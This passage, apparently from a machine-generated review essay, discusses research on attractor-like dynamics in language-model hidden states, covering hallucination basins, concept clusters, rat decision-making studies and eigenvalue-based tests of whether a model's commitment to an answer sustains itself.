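| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.57 | 0.94 |

Cherukuri and Varshney conclude that factual questions produce clear basins while misconceptions produce overlapping ones. The two largest models show the reverse, although with samples of only 1,000.

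The prompt templates for HaluEval and for MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions, include an answer after the question. If the answers came from the dataset, the model was reading true and false statements rather than choosing between them, and any difference in style would help separate the two groups. On MuSiQue, three of the four models reached an AUROC of 1.000 at layer 1 or 3, where hidden states still mostly reflect individual words. A difference in style is therefore a likely explanation for these scores.

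Cherukuri and Varshney moved states from true answers towards the average state for false answers and found that the probability of a hallucination rose. But they generally estimated this probability with a classifier trained on the same two groups of states, so the move should raise the estimate regardless of what the model would write. They also intervened during generation, but on only five prompts.

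### Regions for concepts

In *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications*, Chytas and Singh (2026) apply the attractor idea to topics rather than answers. They gave Llama 3.1 8B seven prompts about each of four fictional worlds, including Harry Potter and Star Wars. At layer 24, the hidden states formed a separate cluster for each world, even though the prompts shared almost no keywords. Programming languages formed clusters at layer 19 and natural languages at layer 27.

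Chytas and Singh propose that the layers act like repeated contractions towards a region for each concept. They approximate the layers up to the cluster by a single map,

v' = Mv + t,

which they apply several times. They choose M and t to reproduce the model's states as closely as possible, but allow only maps that shrink distances. Every such map has exactly one fixed point, so the fitted map will have an attractor whatever the model does. A fair test would compare its errors on new prompts with those of a map that may also stretch distances.

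*Metric Choice Determines Semantic Geometry in LLM Hidden States* reports growing distances between prompts, which are also hard to reconcile with general contraction. Clusters can still form if distances between prompts about the same subject grow more slowly than distances between prompts about different subjects.

Chytas and Singh's practical results are stronger than their evidence for attractors. Subtracting the average state of toxic texts at layer 16 lowered a toxicity score from 71.6 to 37.7, though the output had less overlap with the reference texts. Adding the average state for another programming language made the model translate code into that language. These results show that average states are useful steering directions, but steering along them would also work if they weren't attractors.

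Chytas and Singh suggest that models describing images produce false details when their state drifts from a "visual attractor" towards one for text. Adding the state from the first generated token at every later step reduced these errors, but this doesn't show that the state would stay near the visual attractor without continued intervention. Stopping the intervention after a few tokens would be a better test of that.

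Even a genuine concept attractor wouldn't explain why a model commits to one answer. A region for Myanmar would contain both "Naypyidaw" and "Yangon", so the model could switch from one answer to the other while its state stayed in the region.

### Capture or absence

Liang and colleagues disagree with Cherukuri and Varshney about whether a false answer comes from a basin or from the lack of one. *The Phenomenology of Hallucinations* (Ruscio and Thompson, 2026) supports the second view. It reports that states for unanswerable questions have two to three times the intrinsic dimension of states for factual ones and often split into more than a hundred separate groups, with no common region for "I don't know".

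This does not necessarily contradict the collapse that Cherukuri and Varshney report. Ruscio and Thompson compare kinds of question before the model answers, while Cherukuri and Varshney compare states associated with true and false answers. A set of states can also have little variance and still spread over many directions.

Some false answers may be guesses and others learned misconceptions. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) find that many false answers change when the prompt is reworded, which suggests guessing, since a persistent misconception should survive rewording. A learned falsehood would presumably form the same kind of basin as a learned truth, if either forms one. *Why language models hallucinate* explains false answers without basins. It argues that models produce falsehoods because they can't distinguish them from facts, and that the behavior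 persists because tests reward guessing.

Rewording alone can't settle the question, because output bias can also produce the same false answer repeatedly, as with the code 95991. A more direct experiment would take invented identifiers that receive a confident code and find the stored centre nearest to each at layer 29, where the margin worked best. Researchers could then retrain the adapter without the identifier that centre belongs to, and compare the result with adapters retrained without an unrelated identifier. Removing the nearest fact should change the invented code more often than removing an unrelated one if that fact had captured the state, but equally often if the code came from output bias. The experiment would need several random seeds, because retraining alone may change some answers.

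To test the version of capture that Cherukuri and Varshney propose, researchers would first compute the default state from uninformative prompts. If the proposal is right, states for unseen identifiers should move closer to that default state across layers, while states for learned identifiers should not.

The learned facts are the best place to test whether there are basins at all. An experimenter could displace the state at the end of the prompt in a middle layer, before the model has written any digit, and follow it through the remaining layers. If facts have basins, the state should behave as it does under the map tanh(2x), returning to its fact's centre after a small push and moving to another fact's centre, and so to that fact's code, after a large enough one. If the model only answers from the nearest stored example, similar questions will have similar states, but nothing will pull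 a displaced state back. Current data fit this simpler account at least as well, because they show which states are close together but not whether displaced states return.

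## Testing whether the dynamics sustain themselves after commitment

Neuroscientists similarly ask whether a brain maintains a choice through its own activity or depends on continuing input to do so. They can rarely displace a brain's state as precisely as experimenters can displace a language model's hidden state, so they have developed ways to estimate the answer from recordings of undisturbed activity. In October 2026, *The Internal Dynamics of Decisions*, a single-author preprint that was not peer reviewed, applied one of these methods to both rats and language models.

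### How a recurrent circuit holds a choice

Wang (2002), in *Probabilistic Decision Making by Slow Reverberation in Cortical Circuits*, simulated a brain circuit that decides whether a cloud of dots is moving left or right. One group of neurons receives evidence for left and another for right. Neurons within each group excite one another, and both groups excite a shared pool of inhibitory neurons that suppresses them both. A group that becomes slightly more active than the other therefore increases its own activity and reduces the other's.

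At first the two groups fired at similar, randomly fluctuating rates. Then one group began firing faster than the other, and the circuit settled into one of two attractors, in which the winning group fired about 20 times a second and the losing group about 3 times. The winning group kept firing for two seconds after the one-second stimulus ended, at a rate that did not depend on the strength of the evidence. A system like the toy rule x' = u would have lost the choice as soon as the input stopped.

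Wong and Wang (2006), in *A Recurrent Network Mechanism of Time Integration in Perceptual Decisions*, reduced this model from 2,000 neurons to two variables. They found an unstable state on the boundary between the two basins, like zero in the map tanh(2x). Feedback lets the circuit add up evidence for many hundreds of milliseconds, even though its slowest component fades with a time constant of only 100 milliseconds. For example, if feedback replaces 80 per cent of what fades, the effective time constant is 100/(1 − 0.8), or 500 milliseconds. They also found settings at which the circuit made a clear choice but had no attractor to hold it once the stimulus ended, so a system that settles on a choice can't necessarily hold it.

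Animals hold choices in this way. *Identifying Latent Neural Dynamics with Recognition-Parametrised Gaussian Process Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes mice that heard one of two tones, waited two seconds and then licked left or right. During the wait, activity in a brain area for planning movements predicted the choice, and earlier studies had found this activity consistent with two attractors.

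### A change of regime in rats

Luo, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions*, looked for the moment at which a choice starts to sustain itself. Their 12 rats heard random clicks from the left and right for up to a second, and earned water by turning to the side with more clicks. The researchers recorded hundreds of neurons at a time in the frontal cortex and the striatum, a deeper region connected to it. They then fitted the rule

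dz/dt = F(z, u) + noise,

where z is a summary of the neural activity in a few numbers and u represents the clicks. F(z, 0) describes the autonomous dynamics, meaning what the activity does without a click, and F(z, u) − F(z, 0) is the change that a click adds. Because the clicks came at random times, the gaps between them showed where the activity went by itself.

Early in a trial, the clicks drove most of the movement in the activity. Later the autonomous dynamics took over, and the activity turned roughly at right angles to its earlier direction. Luo and colleagues found the autonomous dynamics weak in every direction early on, so the results don't match the older attractor models in detail. In those models, autonomous dynamics hold the activity close to a line from the start. A flexible model fitted the recordings better than one restricted to the three main attractor hypotheses.

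To estimate when the rat committed in individual trials, the researchers used a simpler model in which evidence builds up to a bound and each neuron then changes how it represents the decision. They found a commitment time in 34.7 per cent of trials, and it varied widely. Clicks influenced the rat's choice before that time but had no measurable effect after it. This test used the 9,397 trials (17 per cent of the total) with at least 0.2 seconds of sound on both sides of the inferred time. When the researchers aligned the trials to the start of the sound instead, the clicks' influence declined smoothly rather than dropping abruptly.

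The rats' choices thus resisted new evidence. In the grid-world experiment, inserted contradictions often overturned even strong preferences, but a contradiction is a much stronger push than a few clicks.

### Persistence as an eigenvalue

*The Internal Dynamics of Decisions* reanalyses Luo and colleagues' recordings with the linear rule described in the first section,

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + noise.

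For the rats, x(t) is a set of eight numbers that summarise the neural activity, and each step lasts 25 milliseconds. The largest eigenvalue of A is the share of a disturbance that remains after one step in the direction where disturbances fade most slowly. With an eigenvalue of 0.90, such a disturbance halves in about 165 milliseconds and falls to 35 per cent after ten steps. With 0.93, it halves in about 240 milliseconds and falls to 48 per cent after ten steps.

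Ordinary regression estimates A badly because electrodes record only some of the neurons. A click may first affect an unrecorded neuron, which passes the effect to a recorded one a moment later, and the regression can't properly separate this delayed input from autonomous activity. The preprint therefore uses the method from *InputDSA* (Huang, Ostrow and colleagues, 2026), which first reconstructs the underlying state from past activity and inputs. In simulations with a true eigenvalue of 0.60, this method returned 0.600 or 0.601 regardless of input strength, while ordinary regression returned values as high as 0.671.

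As the toy maps showed, slower fading doesn't mean a stronger pull towards a state. A linear rule with all its eigenvalues below 1 also has only one resting state for each constant input, so it can't represent two basins.

Pooling trials with different choices makes the eigenvalue even harder to interpret. Suppose some runs of tanh(2x) settle near 0.9575 and equally many near −0.9575, with disturbances of about 0.1. A linear fit to all the runs gives a slope of 0.99, because each run stays near its own resting value, while a fit to either group alone gives 0.17. The preprint makes one fit per session and time window, which presumably combines left and right choices. Unless the input term accounts for the difference between the choices, a higher eigenvalue could mean that disturbances fade more slowly or that the two choices have moved further apart. The preprint claims only that persistence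 increased, since it didn't show that the activity settles.

### The rise in rats

Across the 115 sessions, the eigenvalue averaged about 0.90 before commitment and rose to about 0.93 by 250 milliseconds after it. The median change was smaller, at 0.016, and the eigenvalue rose in 75 sessions. A change from 0.90 to 0.916 increases the share of a disturbance left after ten steps from 35 to 42 per cent.

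The evidence is weaker when the analysis accounts for dependence between sessions from the same rat. One method gives a 95 per cent interval of 0.005 to 0.044 for the mean rise, and another gives −0.007 to 0.070. The rise was larger around the inferred commitment than after the start of the sound (p = 0.027), but this difference depended on the choice of time windows and was not clear across individual rats.

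Huang and colleagues had already found slower fading after commitment in four of the same rats. They also estimated that the clicks' ability to steer the activity fell by a median of 48 per cent. These results only partly support one another, because all three studies use the same recordings and the commitment times come from a model fitted to the neural activity.

In the preprint, the input explained more of the next state's variance after commitment (0.074) than before it (0.055), which seems to contradict the shift away from input. This may be because of how the preprint defined the input. Luo and colleagues and Huang and colleagues used the clicks themselves, but the preprint used the running difference between left and right clicks, together with its latest change. The running difference still reflects the evidence behind a choice after the clicks have stopped mattering, so it can predict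 activity that the brain is sustaining by itself. *BRAID* (2025) warns of the opposite error, that leaving out an external input can make the input's dynamics look like the brain's own.

### Five language models

The preprint applies the same rule to Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. In the first analysis, the models processed statements whose truth depended on an intermediate fact. The state x was the hidden state at one layer over the last 12 tokens, and the input u was the embeddings of those tokens, reduced to eight numbers each.

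The preprint calls a system input-dominated if the input alone explains more of the variance in the next state than the previous state explains in addition. All five models were input-dominated. The input explained 48 to 56 per cent of the variance, and the previous state explained a further 26 to 33 per cent. In the rat orbitofrontal cortex, an area involved in judging value, the input explained only 10 per cent and the previous state explained a further 73 per cent.

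But the label depends on how many numbers describe the input. The table shows the share of variance the input explained in a follow-up analysis with held-out data.

| System | Two input numbers | Eight input numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Rat orbitofrontal cortex | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.20 | 0.58 |

With two input numbers, both models became autonomous-dominated, like the rats. With eight inputs for both the models and the rats, the contrast between them returns, but the inputs still aren't comparable. The rats' eight numbers are all derived from the timing and value of an offered reward, while the models' eight describe the tokens themselves.

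A deeper problem with the label is that a transformer's input at any step is the whole text so far. Because u contains only the embeddings of individual tokens, the analysis can count the influence of earlier text, which reaches the hidden state through attention, as the model's own dynamics. If u contained the full text, it would determine the hidden state exactly, and the previous state would add nothing. The autonomous share of 26 to 33 per cent therefore isn't evidence that a model sustains a state independently of its text.

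The preprint also tests for a change across layers, but the method doesn't work there. Each layer feeds only the next one, and in a simulation of such a chain, the estimate was about 0.5 even though every true eigenvalue was zero. The preprint bases no claims on the layer results.

### No detectable rise during generation

The most relevant test measured the eigenvalue while the models generated text. Each model continued 40 statements that were missing their last word, and the preprint compared the eigenvalue before and after the answer at six depths in the network.

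The first attempt treated the first generated token as the start of the answer, but the answer started there for only 5 to 13 of the 40 statements. None of its 30 comparisons (five models at six depths) showed a significant rise. The second attempt correctly located the start of the answer and kept only runs in which it fell within the first eight generated tokens. This left 14 to 16 statements for each of four models and too few for Gemma. None of the 24 comparisons was significant. Most of the estimated changes in the two attempts were positive, but the smallest p-value was 0.07.

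These results are compatible with no change, a rise like that in rats, or a much larger rise. The 95 per cent intervals were 0.5 to 2.9 wide, while the average curve in rats rose by 0.03. The width of an interval generally shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so reducing the narrowest interval from 0.5 to 0.03 would take about 280 times as much data.

Feedback between output and input makes the eigenvalue hard to estimate, and more data would not solve this. During generation the model picks each token using its current state, and that token becomes its next input. If a system follows x' = 0.2x + 0.7u and its input u always equals its state x, it behaves exactly like x' = 0.9x, so an undisturbed recording can't show whether the eigenvalue is 0.2 or 0.9. In a language model, random sampling reduces this overlap between input and state, but in the preprint's simulations the estimate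 became unreliable and could exceed 1 when the input depended strongly on the state. Huang and colleagues describe the same limitation and note that control engineers have methods for such closed loops, which the preprint did not use.

The test may also come too late, because it checks for a change at the first token of the answer, and in long reasoning a model's preference can become stable well before then. If that also happened here, both windows came after commitment, and there was no transition between them. The second attempt had at most seven generated tokens before the answer, which leaves little room to look for an earlier transition.

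A rat also has to keep its choice until it can act on it, whereas a model has finished the task once it has written its answer. The preprint acknowledges that this difference could produce a rise in one system but not the other, regardless of their architecture.

### One task, six kinds of network

The preprint compares six kinds of small network trained on a simulated version of the click task, to separate the effects of architecture from those of the task. Three were recurrent, with a state that feeds back into itself: a plain recurrent network, a GRU and an LSTM. The other three, a simple layered network, a convolutional network and a transformer, had no such feedback and worked from a window of recent input. In one version of the task the clicks continued until the end, and in the other a silent delay came before the response. The networks were almost equally accurate, at about 95 per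 cent on the first version and 93 per cent on the second.

The preprint dated commitment to the moment when the probability of one choice rose above 0.9, provided it never fell below 0.5 afterwards. On the version with a delay, the median change in the eigenvalue was between 0.008 and 0.116 in the three recurrent kinds of network and between −0.017 and 0.003 in the three feedforward kinds. All three recurrent kinds would rank above all three feedforward kinds by chance one time in 20.

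The result was much less consistent on the version without a delay. The recurrent networks still had larger rises as a group (p = 0.013), but the convolutional network's rise of 0.044 was larger than that of two of the three recurrent kinds. When the preprint used the same commitment times for every network, taken from an ideal observer of the clicks, the difference between the groups was no longer significant without a delay (p = 0.21) but was still significant with one.

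The eigenvalue can therefore detect self-sustained activity when a system has to hold a choice without input. But the feedforward networks chose correctly after the delay without a rise in persistence, because the clicks were still in their input window and the networks could work out the choice again at every step. A language model can do the same by rereading its text, so it could be fully committed without any change in the eigenvalue.

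This control does not show whether generation can produce a rise, because the trained transformer made choices about clicks and was never given its own output as input.

### What a test on long reasoning would need

The preprint describes long chains of reasoning as the natural next experiment. They would provide hundreds of tokens before and after the model commits to an answer, and researchers could find that point by stopping the model at successive points and asking for its answer. Comparing these runs with others of similar length, in which the model's preference was still changing at the same point, would show whether any rise in the eigenvalue is specific to commitment. Researchers would need to fit the dynamics separately for each final answer, because pooling answers can produce a high eigenvalue by itself.

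Better still, researchers could avoid estimating A from undisturbed text because, as Farid points out, they can run a transformer millions of times, observe it completely and differentiate it exactly. They could hold the text fixed and calculate how a small change in the cached states at one token affects the hidden states 10, 50 or 200 tokens later. Comparing these effects before and after commitment would measure persistence directly, without the problem of output becoming input. Derivatives describe only the effects of small changes, so looking for a threshold between two answers would still require patches of increasing size.

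A language-model version of the silent delay would test whether the states can hold an answer when the model can't attend to its earlier reasoning. After the model commits, the experimenter adds a fixed passage on an unrelated subject and lets each new token attend only to the 20 most recent tokens, including itself. The first token of the text can stay visible because it can't contain information about later tokens. The experimenter then compares the probabilities of the possible answers at different points in the passage.

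The architecture limits how long an answer can persist. *The Internal Dynamics of Decisions* notes that a chain without feedback can hold a trace of its input only for as many steps as it has stages. In this experiment, information can move forward at most 19 tokens per layer, or 532 tokens in a 28-layer model. Any preference beyond that distance must come from the passage or the model's general tendencies, so measurements there serve as a check on the experiment.

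Within the limit, the answer might fade gradually with distance, like a decaying memory, or stay almost as strong until near the end. If it stayed strong, that would suggest that later states actively restore it, particularly if they also corrected a weak patch but switched to the other answer after a strong one. The short attention window may disrupt the model in other ways, so the same passage should also follow runs stopped before commitment. Jaca and colleagues found no lasting trace of an altered prompt after putting it out of reach in a similar way, but their alteration was tiny, and the difference between two settled answers should be much larger.
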